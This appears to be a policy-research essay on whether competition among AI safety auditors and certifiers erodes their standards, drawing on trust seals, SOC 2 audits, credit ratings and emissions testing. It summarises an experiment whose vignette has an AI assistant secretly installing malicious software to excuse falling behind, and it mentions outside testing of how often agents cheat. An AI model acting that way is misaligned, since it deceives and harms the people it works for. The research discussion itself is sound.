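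Outside verdicts have a similar problem, because they can rest on very different amounts of work. A newspaper could report that "METR agreed" after either its lightweight review of one document or its later work with extensive private data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance to make the difference visible. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they can rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the lowest level the best existing practice and the top two not yet feasible.

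Readers can compare one claim with an outside check of it, or compare several models on the same outside test, and AISI expects to test other developers' models in future. Finding out which developer is the most optimistic would require several developers to give numerical estimates of the same risk over the same period, and one outsider with equal access to all of them to publish the differences. No one has done this yet. METR's pilot included four developers, but its terms discouraged comparing them.

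## Whether readers tell one evaluator from another

A lenient evaluator can devalue a careful one's certificates only if readers treat the two alike, in which case the careful one can't benefit from a better reputation. Most of the evidence on shared reputations so far came from chemical plants and product recalls. Experiments with AI, a study of website trust seals and a recent scandal over security audits involve people more like those who will read AI safety certificates.

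### Blaming all AIs for the conduct of one

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, had American adults read a short story about a day at work. In one version, an assistant installs malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and disrupts everybody's work. In the other, the assistant installs ordinary software and nothing goes wrong. The assistant was an AI for some participants and a human for others. Participants then rated from 1 to 7, separately for the assistant and for others of its kind, how likely they were to do bad things such as breaking the law against orders.

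In the first experiment, 720 participants answered questions about chatbot assistants or human personal assistants. In the second, the assistant had a name (Ezal), and 684 participants answered questions about "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". Higher ratings mean participants expected worse conduct.

| Group that participants judged | After ordinary conduct | After misconduct | Change for the group | Change for the assistant itself |
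|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 | +1.90 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 | +2.63 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 | +2.79 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 | +2.88 |

In the first experiment, people thought worse of chatbots after reading about one bad chatbot, and worse of human assistants after reading about one bad human assistant. The shift was larger for chatbots, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). In the second experiment, one AI's misconduct lowered people's opinion of all AIs, while one human's misconduct hardly changed their opinion of humanity. In both experiments, opinions of AIs shifted by between 0.8 and 0.9 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call large.

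The "double standard" in the title refers to how far opinions moved. Even after reading about a malicious AI, participants still expected AIs in general to behave better than humans in general. Manoli and colleagues suspect that people have too little experience with AIs to hold settled views about them. Someone who has dealt with thousands of people learns little about humanity from one more, but may have used only two or three AI systems.

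The participants knew which assistant was to blame, and in the second experiment they also knew its name. So people may generalise from one AI to others even when they can easily tell them apart, because they assume that AIs are much alike. This casts doubt on the idea that naming the evaluator on a certificate would be enough to protect careful evaluators.

However, the participants knew nothing about any other AI. A customer choosing between two products can look up each one's record, and would probably generalise less. The experiments also used a single invented story, and participants gave their ratings straight away, so the results can't show whether the effect lasts a week. Manoli and colleagues dropped nearly a fifth of the people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding the story, which may have left an unusually attentive group. The second experiment changed several things at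 once, so it can't show whether the name, the broader groups or the request to rate both humans and AIs protected humanity's reputation.

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 experiments with 3,724 participants on mistakes by AI systems in government, for example in allocating benefits. Participants generalised more from an algorithm's failure to other algorithms than from a person's failure to other people, and they saw algorithms as a more uniform group. These results differ somewhat from the first experiment by Manoli and colleagues, which found no clear gap between chatbots and human assistants. Both teams found, however, that one AI's failure damages the reputation of other AIs.

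Both teams studied AI systems, not certificates. Their results bear most directly on self-assessments: after one developer's model misbehaves, customers may trust other developers' models less, whatever those developers' system cards contain. Outside evaluators are firms staffed by people, so the closest comparison may be the human personal assistants, who also belong to a narrow occupation. Human assistants as a group lost 0.82 points, less than a third of what the culprit lost. A more direct test would be to show people certificates from two named evaluators, reveal that one of them had passed a dangerous system, and measure how far people lowered their ratings of the other.

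### Trust seals on websites

In the early 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified how sites treated visitors' personal data. Visitors could not check this themselves. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman tested whether sites with seals deserved more trust than sites without them.

In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman checked more than 500,000 popular sites from a large internet provider's list against the verdicts of SiteAdvisor, a service that warned users about untrustworthy sites. SiteAdvisor marked 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, but only 2.5% of the others. The difference persisted after Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and, roughly, its type.

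This is adverse selection. According to Edelman, TRUSTe checked its applicants only lightly, and a site with something to hide had more to gain from a seal. A visitor who understood the data would have been roughly twice as suspicious of a site because it had a TRUSTe seal. That is worse than any outcome in the worked example above, where even the least informative certificate slightly raised the chance that a developer was safe.

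TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every site it certified had first had to change something. But a rejection rate does not rule out adverse selection, because the applicants may have been even less trustworthy than the sites TRUSTe certified. If all the rejected applicants were untrustworthy, and 5.4% of the accepted ones were too, then about 17% of all applicants were untrustworthy. If TRUSTe's rejections were unrelated to trustworthiness, the figure was 5.4%. Either way, the rate among applicants was at least twice the rate among sites without a seal.

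A better defence is that TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor judged different things. TRUSTe's standards covered privacy and informed choice about the use of personal data, so a site might have met them and still received a warning for something else. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. These points weaken the finding that TRUSTe was careless, but they don't help the visitor, who saw the word "trust" and probably did not read the standard.

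Edelman measured sites and did not measure what visitors believed. But a dishonest site has no reason to display a seal that visitors distrust, so the number of bad sites with seals suggests that their owners, at least, expected visitors to find the seal reassuring.

TRUSTe's name was on its seal, and Edelman calls it the best-known authority of its kind. He contrasts it with BBBOnline, a less famous competitor with somewhat stricter requirements. People could tell the two seals apart at a glance without knowing which was harder to earn.

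### How a SOC 2 report works

Companies that buy software ought to read more carefully than casual visitors to a website. Before handing data to a supplier, many ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's controls over that data. *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, in the Journal of Accountancy, includes an explanation by Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute.

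In a SOC 2 examination, the supplier first describes its system and the controls that protect it. A licensed accountant, who must be independent of the supplier, then decides what could go wrong, designs tests, collects evidence and forms an opinion. The examination can cover any combination of five subjects: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether the system processes data correctly. Two suppliers that both "have SOC 2" may therefore have passed different examinations. Pawlicki stresses that a SOC 2 report is not a certification, though vendors often sell it as one. She says it offers the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts.

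In a Type 2 report, the accountant checks whether the controls worked over a period of time. Discourse's *CDCK 2026 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2026), for example, covers a forum-software company for the year to 31 May 2026 and includes about thirty pages recording the accountant's tests. A customer who reads them can see what the accountant tested.

SOC 2 reports are also meant for experts. According to *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* in the Journal of Accountancy, suppliers may give them only to specified parties who know enough about the system to understand them. The article also describes dozens of software vendors that have entered the business to help suppliers gather evidence. Many refer suppliers to accountants in a network they have built, and some promise to complete the process in weeks or even hours. An accountant who depends on these referrals has a reason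 not to disappoint the vendor, much as a rating agency has a reason not to disappoint the issuer.

### The accusations against Delve

Delve, one of these vendors, promised to use AI agents to cut the work to days. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and by July 2025 investors valued it at $300 million. According to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, one of the founders told the business magazine Inc. in January 2026 that Delve had more than 1,000 customers.

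In December 2025, an anonymous email told several hundred of Delve's clients that their reports had leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet and were identical. Delve's chief executive confirmed the leak but told clients that it did not affect the validity of their reports. On 18 March 2026, an anonymous author who claimed to work for one of these clients published a long article accusing Delve of fraud.

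An auditor is supposed to examine the evidence before reaching a conclusion. The central allegation in *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) is that the company Delve wrote the tests and the auditors' conclusions itself, before any independent review, and that audit firms signed them. Over 99% of Delve's clients had allegedly gone through two audit firms in the previous six months. Delve's software allegedly supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place. It also allegedly let new clients publish a web page listing their security measures before doing any work, including measures they never took.

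The author's account of buying from Delve, if true, is evidence of how readers judge evaluators. Delve first offered a price of $15,000. The author's company bargained it down to $13,000, and Delve cut it to $6,000 once the company made clear that it was considering a competitor. The company noticed warning signs but judged Delve by its other clients, reasoning that what was good enough for the well-known start-ups on the list must be all right. The company was not entirely deceived, since it knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies to avoid spending a week rewriting them.

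Delve denies the accusations. On 20 March it said that its templates were only starting points, which clients were responsible for reviewing and changing, and that reports overlap because most companies adopt the same standard set of controls. It also said that clients could choose their own auditor or one from a network of independent, accredited firms that other vendors also used. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that on 3 April the founders described the articles as part of a "coordinated smear campaign", based on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. By then Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, had removed the company.

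Corporate Compliance Insights cautions that the allegations are unproven, and no court or regulator is known to have ruled on them. Sherry adds that some people suspected a competitor was behind the anonymous article. One client, the dictation company Wispr Flow, said its own review had found gaps "between policy and implementation". Such gaps fit the accusations, but a careful review would also find them at many companies whose auditors had done nothing wrong.

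### What the accountants' institute did

The AICPA has not published a finding about Delve, but its guidance bears on one part of Delve's defence, that "everyone uses templates". Reports can properly share a list of controls. But Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, which does not mention Delve, explains that an accounting firm's work breaks professional standards if its reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical from client to client. If the leaked reports are identical in all these respects, the use of templates is not an adequate defence of the auditors.

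The AICPA relies on peer review, in which accountants inspect another firm's work. In May 2026 it told reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm works implausibly fast or shows other warning signs, reviewers may need to compare about five files from different partners. From June, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of forthcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work. The AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026), published in April, covers business ties between auditors and software vendors. According to the Journal of Accountancy, it advises accountants to look hard at any contract that hands control, judgement or access to evidence to the vendor. Peer review cannot cover people who sign reports without a licence, a practice Pawlicki says violates state law.

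One file is often not enough for a trained reviewer, so it is not enough for a customer either. A template is obvious when five reports are compared, but each customer usually has only its own supplier's report, and the rules on who may read SOC 2 reports make it hard to collect more. The clients saw the alleged pattern only after somebody leaked hundreds of reports.

If one careless audit firm signs 1% of all SOC 2 reports, a customer that reads 20 reports a year has less than a 2% chance of receiving at least two from that firm. A customer that reads 200 has about a 60% chance, but somebody still has to notice. A savvy business partner will spot a cookie-cutter report, according to Journal of Accountancy, and a large bank's purchasing department might. But if the allegations are roughly right, hundreds of such reports circulated among business customers, and the alarm came from an anonymous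 leaker.

### Whether other companies' reports lost value

Just over six weeks before the article about Delve appeared, accountants predicted the kind of damage that the shared-reputation view describes. Jeff Krull of the accounting firm Baker Tilly told the Journal of Accountancy that even if there are 100 good reports, people post the one bad one on social media. These accountants compete with the cheap firms they warned about, but the scandal soon provided a rough test of their prediction.

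Delve's clients looked for better-known firms. Wispr Flow hired Drata, an established competitor. The sales-software company 11x announced that it would change provider, and Bland, which makes AI agents for phone calls, hired an independent auditor to check its controls. Lovable, an AI coding company, said it had already moved to Vanta in late 2025, before the public accusations. In its investor research report *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, Sacra expects the scandal to help established vendors like Vanta, because Delve's clients have to redo their reports and buyers now see more risk in fast, cheap compliance.

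Companies that announced a switch seem to have expected customers to distinguish a SOC 2 report obtained through Delve from one obtained through Vanta or Drata. They would have gained little from the announcement if they thought customers had stopped believing all SOC 2 reports. So far, this favours the view that readers tell evaluators apart by reputation.

However, Vanta and Drata, like Delve, are software vendors. An accountant still has to examine the controls and sign the report, and Wispr Flow and Lovable named the new vendor in their announcements but not the accountant. Only Bland emphasised the independent auditor. These companies may just have moved to a more famous brand, and the TRUSTe case shows that a more famous brand is not necessarily a stricter evaluator.

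There is much less evidence about the customers who read the reports, and it consists of advice and advertising. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) quotes an adviser, Jeff Brown, who points out that a SOC 2 report was never a guarantee of security. In May, *The Delve Scandal* (2026), from the law firm Jackson Lewis, warned buyers not to treat the report as a box to tick. In June, Kelly (2026), writing for internal auditors in *Boardroom*, described growing pressure on boards to distinguish credible assurance from rubber-stamped reviews. The advice to look harder at individual reports suggests that advisers do not think the whole category is worthless, and that most readers are not yet looking closely.

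*While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing* (Constantin, 2026) suggests that customers also kept asking for SOC 2 reports. In June the vendor Scytale paid for billboards in New York reminding start-ups that a prospective customer had just asked for one. But an advertisement is not neutral evidence, and a customer may keep requiring a report because its purchasing rules do, while caring less and less about what the report contains.

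In the Delve case, readers seem to have treated good and bad reports alike until the exposure, then begun to tell them apart, at least by brand. Nothing suggests that demand for SOC 2 reports collapsed. But a smaller loss of confidence in all of them could easily have gone unnoticed, because customers don't pay separately for a supplier's report, so there is no price that reflects how much they value it. Such a loss can be measured better in accounting scandals, because the disgraced auditor's other clients have share prices.

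### The readers of AI certificates

Members of the public in the AI experiments generalised readily. Website visitors apparently gave dishonest sites good reason to display a seal. Business customers had much better documents and stronger reasons to read them, yet the alleged problem with Delve's reports came to light only through a leak. Expertise seems to help readers mostly once someone gives them a means of comparison.

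Businesses are the main readers of certificates for AI agents. The joint offering of a SOC 2 examination and certification to the AIUC-1 standard goes to the same purchasing departments that now read SOC 2 reports, and they will presumably read it the same way. Most will have one certificate per supplier and little time. Insurers should be better at telling evaluators apart, since they see many companies' documents and lose money if they misjudge them.

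Frontier model evaluations have a more mixed readership. The board committees that receive the auditors' findings under the White House accord can question the auditors, so they are best placed to recognise careless work. But each committee sees only one company's audit and shares that company's interest in a good result. Most members of the public will never read a certificate and will hear about evaluators when something goes wrong. This puts them in roughly the same position as the participants in the experiments by Manoli and colleagues.

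Readers can check certificates about a model's behaviour more easily than certificates about a company's controls. SiteAdvisor exposed the weakness of TRUSTe's seal because anyone could visit a certified website and see what it did. Outsiders can test a released AI model in the same way, as Gray Swan does when it measures how often agents cheat, so an evaluator that vouched for a badly behaved agent would risk being publicly contradicted. But outsiders cannot check whether a developer's staff investigated a particular alarm from their monitoring software. The audits that the accord requires mostly cover such controls, so they resemble SOC 2 reports more than website seals. A careless auditor's report could look much like a careful one's until somebody compared the working papers.

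## Whether competition among evaluators lowers standards

The White House accord and new state laws will probably give developers more evaluators to choose from. Fathom expects these evaluators to compete on quality, while LawAI expects them to be lenient with clients who could switch to a competitor. Few AI evaluators have a track record, so there is not yet enough evidence from AI to settle the disagreement. Credit ratings and car inspections have long records, and researchers have measured what happened in those industries when clients had more evaluators to choose from.

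### How credit ratings work

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay. S&P and Fitch use letters that run from AAA down to D, for default, and Moody's uses a similar scale. Plus and minus signs divide most of the letters into steps, so a move from A− to A is one step. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are "investment grade", and the rest are "speculative", or junk. Many funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds.

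Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. That worked only while customers didn't share the ratings, and sharing became harder to prevent as photocopying got cheaper. In the early 1970s the agencies switched to charging issuers and giving the ratings away. As Becker and Milbourn explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), the issuers who pay for ratings want high ones, because a high rating makes borrowing cheaper, while the investors who get them free generally want accurate ones. In 2008, S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, or about $212,000 for a $500 million bond.

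### Fitch's growth and its rivals' ratings

Moody's and S&P long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. Fitch, founded in 1913, stayed much smaller until new managers recapitalised it in 1989. It then grew, partly through mergers. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in most forms of transport.

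Becker and Milbourn used this unevenness to study competition, which they measured by Fitch's share of all bond ratings in each of 24 industries for each year from 1995 to 2006. They then examined only the ratings that S&P and Moody's gave. If Fitch had no effect on the two incumbents, their ratings should have been equally high and equally informative whatever Fitch's share.

When Fitch's market share was one standard deviation (14 percentage points) larger, S&P's ratings of companies were 0.19 steps higher on average, as if one company in five had moved up a step. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself in other years and allowed for changes in its accounts, the effect fell to one company in nine. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17. The effect was stronger for companies with heavy debts, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

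The incumbents' ratings also tracked bond yields, the returns that investors demand, less closely where there was more competition. Investors want higher yields on riskier bonds, so informative ratings should track yields closely. The link was roughly a third weaker in industries and years with a lot of competition (the 75th percentile, where Fitch's share was about 31%) than in those with little (the 25th percentile, where it was about 13%).

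Finally, ratings became worse at predicting default. Companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies when there was little competition, but only 2.2 times as likely when there was a lot.

This last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, though it is the most striking of the three results. The regression behind it implies that the default rate of junk-rated companies fell from about 2.4% to 1.0%, while that of investment-grade companies rose from about 0.3% to 0.5%. Most of the narrowing therefore came from junk-rated companies defaulting less often. Inflated ratings alone would have raised the default rate of junk-rated companies, because promoting the best of them leaves the weaker ones behind. The comparison also does not adjust for the year, and because Fitch's share was rising, it partly compares earlier years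 with later ones.

When Becker and Milbourn controlled for the year, the industry and each company's accounts, ratings still lost almost two thirds of their power to predict default. But the data contain fewer than 200 defaults. The effect was about half as large and only borderline significant in the most demanding version, which lets ratings be more informative in some years and industries than in others.

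Ratings shopping cannot explain these results. S&P and Moody's rate almost every bond that companies sell to the American public, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company cannot hide a disappointing rating. If the ratings became too high, S&P and Moody's must have changed how they rated. Becker and Milbourn suspect that the agencies had less reason to protect their reputations, because a reputation is worth less when a rival takes part of the future profits. The evaluator in the earlier example gained from leniency only if its chance of exposure was below 6%. If a newcomer halved its profits, it would gain from leniency whenever the chance was below 12%.

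This would be worse than the damage in the shared-reputation view, because the strict evaluator would loosen its standards as well as lose credibility. The newcomer doesn't have to be very lenient to cause this, since Fitch's ratings were only about 0.2 steps higher than its rivals' ratings of the same bonds.

### Whether hidden changes in industries explain the result

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the question with the same measure of competition and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. They controlled for unobservable industry effects, which are features of an industry that influence both its ratings and Fitch's market share but do not appear in the data. They concluded that competition does not inflate ratings, which fits the view that agencies will not sacrifice their reputations to please issuers.

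The disagreement is about why Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Suppose property companies became safer during these years in a way their accounts did not show, perhaps because they signed longer leases with better tenants. S&P and Moody's would have been right to raise their ratings. If the same improvement attracted investors who wanted another opinion, Fitch's share would also have risen. Ratings and competition would then have increased together without either causing the other.

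Even a small hidden change could produce an association as strong as the one-in-five result. Fitch's share in real estate rose by 25 percentage points, so an unseen improvement there worth a third of a step would be enough, if there was no such improvement in industries where Fitch's share stayed flat.

Becker and Milbourn controlled for constant differences between industries and for nationwide changes from year to year. Those controls could miss a change within one industry over time, so they looked for signs of one. Fitch's share was unrelated to how much an industry borrowed, how many ratings it needed or how profitable it was. Company accounts predicted defaults equally well whether Fitch's share was high or low, so Fitch had not just grown where defaults were hard to foresee. The bonds that Fitch rated tended to have slightly lower ratings from S&P and Moody's, which suggests that Fitch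 was not picking the safest ones. These are good tests of the explanations they cover, but Bae and colleagues are concerned with influences that nobody measured.

Becker and Milbourn also tried to get around the problem by replacing Fitch's actual share with a prediction. They took its 1995 share in each industry and assumed that every industry would move in a straight line to the same share, about 35%, by 2006. Events after 1995 could not affect this prediction. The estimated effect became larger, in one version about fifteen times the original. They take this as support for the direction of the effect and warn against inferring much about its size. The jump is so large that the prediction may also be picking up something besides competition. Industries where Fitch had a small share in 1995 may have differed from the rest in other ways that affected their later ratings.

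The data also provide less evidence than the 1.1 million ratings suggest, because competition varied only between 24 industries and 12 years. Becker and Milbourn calculated margins of error as if successive years in one industry were separate pieces of evidence. If property companies had unusually high ratings for five years running, all for the same reason, those years are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

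The finding by Bae and colleagues also has limits. Strict controls for industry remove much of the variation in Fitch's share, which makes a small effect harder to detect. Their conclusion is about rating levels, so it does not bear directly on the results for yields and defaults, although hidden changes in an industry could have distorted those too. American corporate bonds therefore offer only weak evidence that a third agency lowered the standards of the other two. If it did, their ratings probably rose by a fraction of a step.

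The evidence from ratings of government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that DBRS, a smaller agency, was relatively lenient as it tried to establish itself. Greater pressure from regulators made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings for market share.

### Mortgage securities before 2008

Issuers had much more control over the ratings of mortgage securities. To create a commercial mortgage security, a bank pools loans on offices, shops and apartment blocks, and sells claims on the repayments. The bank ranks the claims by seniority, and losses fall on the junior ones first. If junior claims make up 15% of the pool, holders of the senior, AAA-rated claims lose nothing until losses exceed 15%. The smaller the share of junior claims that a rating agency requires, the more AAA-rated claims the bank can sell.

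*Rating Shopping in the CMBS Market* (Cohen, 2011) describes how banks hired rating agencies. A bank sent details of the loans to Moody's, S&P and Fitch, and each told the bank how big a cushion it would require. The bank then hired two or three of them, for average fees of between $1.25 million and nearly $2 million each, and used the largest cushion that any of the hired agencies required. If the three had asked for 12%, 14% and 17%, for example, the bank could hire the first two and provide 14%, and investors would not hear about the 17%.

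The cushions shrank considerably between 2001 and 2004 and then stayed around 12% until the end of 2007. More borrowers later fell behind on the loans made from 2004 to 2007 than on earlier ones. A smaller cushion could still have been an honest response to loans that looked safer at the time, so Cohen collected more than 750 reports in which the agencies had recorded their own assessments of the loans. The sample covered about $645 billion of securities. After accounting for those assessments, the cushions still varied with circumstances that should have affected only the incentives to shop for ratings or inflate them. Cohen does not determine how much of this variation was due to banks picking the most lenient agencies and how much to agencies lowering their demands to win work.

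*Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation as a Game of Incomplete Information* (Chu, 2013) modelled both causes by treating hiring as an auction in which agencies bid with smaller cushions. It used the agencies' reports on individual loans as evidence of what they really believed. It estimated that the hired agencies believed the average AAA-rated claim deserved about Baa3, which is Moody's lowest investment-grade rating and nine steps below the top. The estimate depends on assumptions about how agencies weigh honesty against winning business. However, the inferred beliefs helped to predict pools' later losses, even among pools with the same cushion, so they seem to contain some real information about risk.

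All three agencies had been important in the market from the start, so no newcomer set off this decline. Competition mattered because banks usually needed ratings from only two of them. In Chu's data, about 83% of deals had exactly two ratings, so an agency that asked for too large a cushion could expect to be left out.

Bonds with the same credit rating have had very different default rates, depending on the kind of bond. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* summarises a study by Cornaggia and colleagues of Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010. Structured securities, which include mortgage-backed securities, defaulted far more often than other bonds with the same rating, while bonds issued by public bodies defaulted much less. Moody's downgraded structured securities more than ten times as often as it upgraded them, but upgraded municipal and government bonds slightly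 more often than it downgraded them. Cornaggia and colleagues also simulated banks that held structured securities but estimated the securities' risk from the default record of company bonds with the same rating. These banks lost an average of 99% of their capital.

Structured securities were Moody's largest source of revenue between 2000 and 2008, and bonds issued by public bodies were consistently its smallest. This fits the suspicion that agencies were most lenient with their most valuable clients. But the agencies also relied on optimistic models, and an honest mistake about property prices would have affected a whole class of securities at once, so comparing classes cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

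Much of the contrast with corporate bonds comes from who controls the information. S&P can rate a company from its published accounts without asking permission, but it could not rate a pool of mortgages if the bank withheld the details. *Race to the Top* (Wang and Xu, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model, in which competition worsens rating inflation when agencies publish only the ratings that issuers pay for, and reduces it when agencies can also publish unsolicited ratings. Both situations occur in AI, since outsiders can test a released model without permission but need the developer's permission to examine its internal controls. The audits under the White House accord need that permission, so they resemble mortgage ratings in this respect.

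### A stricter newcomer in insurance

Insurers also get ratings of their ability to pay claims. For most of the twentieth century, nearly all American property insurers that had a rating got it from one agency, A.M. Best. Its reputation suffered after a crisis in liability insurance in the mid-1980s and a series of natural disasters that bankrupted many insurers. S&P entered the market in the late 1980s. It rated only 25 property insurers in full in 1992, but more than 250 by the end of the 1990s.

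According to *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012), S&P won these clients with a stricter scale. In their explanation, each grade covers a range of risk. Suppose the incumbent's top grade covers insurers whose yearly chance of failure ranges evenly from 0% to 0.4%. Customers can't tell where in that range an insurer falls, so they treat one with a 0.05% chance as if its chance were 0.2%. A newcomer can then reserve its top grade for insurers below 0.1%. The strongest insurers will pay for that grade because it separates them from weaker companies with the same grade from the incumbent. They would have no reason to pay a lenient newcomer, whose top grade would also include those weaker companies.

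To test this, Doherty and colleagues used financial statements to estimate every insurer's chance of failing within a year. From 1989 to 1998, the average insurer rated by S&P was 56% less likely to fail than the average insurer rated by A.M. Best. Yet the two agencies' average grades were about the same, so S&P demanded more for each grade.

The insurers that both agencies rated show the same pattern. The agencies agreed in 57.7% of cases, while S&P gave the lower grade in 38.3% and the higher one in 4.0%. The raw gap understates how much stricter S&P was, because insurers tended to apply for ratings when they expected to do well. After correction for this, S&P's standard was about 0.43 grades tougher on a scale of four broad grades.

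A.M. Best responded by dividing its grades more finely, not by lowering its standards. In 1992 it split its top grade, A+, into A++ and A+, and divided B+ in the same way. Insurers with the new A++ had an average 0.18% chance of failing each year, compared with 0.27% for those with A+. Customers could now distinguish two groups of insurers that had shared a grade. Doherty and colleagues caution that the timing alone does not prove that S&P's arrival caused the change.

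S&P may also have pressured insurers into becoming clients. In 1991 it began to publish ratings that insurers had not requested, based only on public information, and for three years it gave none of them more than BBB. A strong insurer might have bought a full rating to escape that ceiling, but Doherty and colleagues found that insurers with an unrequested rating were not clearly more likely to buy a full one.

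The newcomer's advantage faded, and by 2000 the insurers that S&P rated were no longer significantly safer than those that A.M. Best rated. The strongest insurers had been the first to want a second rating, and weaker ones followed. S&P was also an unusual newcomer, because it had rated corporate debt since the early twentieth century. About 70% of its insurance clients belonged to groups whose debt it already rated. Customers recognised its name, and a scandal could damage its large business elsewhere.

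Insurers paid for their ratings, as bond issuers did, but insurers' customers had more reason to care about accuracy. A business that buys liability cover loses money if the insurer fails, and many brokers would not recommend an insurer that A.M. Best rated below A−. Households care less, since state guarantee funds cover more of their losses. Consistent with this, insurers that sold a larger share of their policies to businesses were more likely to pay for S&P's stricter rating.

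A more recent comparison suggests that agencies in this market can be even stricter than the government. In *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?*, Basten and Kartasheva (2025) found that A.M. Best assessed insurers' exposure to natural disasters more adequately than American regulators did through their capital rules.

### Emissions tests in New York

Car owners who need an emissions certificate gain almost nothing from a strict evaluator, because they want to keep driving and other people breathe most of the pollution. In New York State, private garages do the testing and the state sets the price, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete by charging less. Most of them also repair cars, and a loyal customer's repairs are worth far more than the test fee. Owners whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following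 year.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. For each facility, they counted the others within 0.2 miles. They compared pass rates, controlling for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the neighbourhood and the year.

| Tests compared | Change in the pass rate for each extra rival nearby (percentage points) |
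|---|---|
| All facilities | +0.09 |
| Facilities that test only their own fleets | No increase |
| Cars from model year 2000 or earlier | +0.25 |
| Cars from model year 2001 or later | About 0 |
| Established facilities | +0.07 |
| Facilities in their first year | +0.29 |

About 7% of cars failed, so each extra rival meant a pass for roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The results for fleets make it unlikely that something else about crowded areas was responsible. A city's own garage for its police cars has no customers to lose, and its pass rate did not rise when there were other facilities nearby.

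Competition raised pass rates only for older cars, which suggests that garages cheated by erasing stored fault codes shortly before the test. After the codes are erased, the car's computer needs some driving time to check its systems again, and it shows which checks it has not finished. The rules allow two unfinished checks on cars from 2000 or earlier but only one on newer cars, so cheating this way is much harder on those.

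New garages responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. They had few regular customers, could not attract any with a lower price, and often closed within two years. New garages with no rivals nearby were about one percentage point stricter than established ones.

The effect of competition was small compared with total leniency. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies from California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. The estimate for all facilities implies that five nearby rivals would turn only about 6% of failures into passes. Even a garage with no nearby rivals wants to keep its customers, so limiting the number of evaluators would leave most of the problem in place.

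Licensing did not prevent it either. Every garage had a state licence, and inspectors carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010. Stricter standards can also fail if evaluators have enough discretion. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

### When a client chooses the strict evaluator

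A simple inequality helps to explain why the newcomer was strict in insurance and the new garages were lenient. A client prefers a strict evaluator when

q × S > T

where q is the client's chance of passing the strict evaluation, S is the value of a strict pass to the client, and T is the value of a lenient pass. This assumes that the lenient evaluator passes everyone, that the two charge the same fee, and that a client who fails gets nothing.

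A developer with a 90% chance of passing the strict evaluation will choose it if a strict pass is worth at least 11% more than a lenient one. A developer with a 50% chance needs it to be worth at least twice as much. Strict evaluators therefore attract the clients most confident of their own safety, as S&P did. But if readers treat every pass alike, no client with any doubt about passing will choose the strict evaluator. New York treats all emissions certificates alike, so one from a strict tester is worth no more to a driver.

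If clients can fail with a strict evaluator and then quietly go to the lenient one, they risk only an extra fee and some time by trying the strict one first. Strict evaluators would win more business this way, but nobody would learn which systems had failed their evaluations.

S&P's record shows that an evaluator's strictness can vary. In the 1990s, S&P was the stricter of two agencies rating insurers. In the following decade, banks hired it more often than its rivals to rate commercial mortgage securities, while ratings in that market became too generous. Clients paid for the ratings in both markets, but rules for banks and funds gave an AAA rating a value of its own, while no law required an insurer to have an S&P rating.

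It still matters who pays the evaluator. Becker and Milbourn point to research in which competition improved stock analysts' forecasts. Investors who use those forecasts pay for them indirectly and soon find out whether a short-term forecast was right. Money and Banking describes a study that compared Indian rating agencies' ratings of the same debt. Agencies that also sold other services to the issuer rated it 0.3 steps higher than agencies that did not, and issuers that bought those services defaulted more often than others in the same rating category. An AI auditor that also advises developers on their controls could be similarly tempted to be lenient, however many competitors it had.

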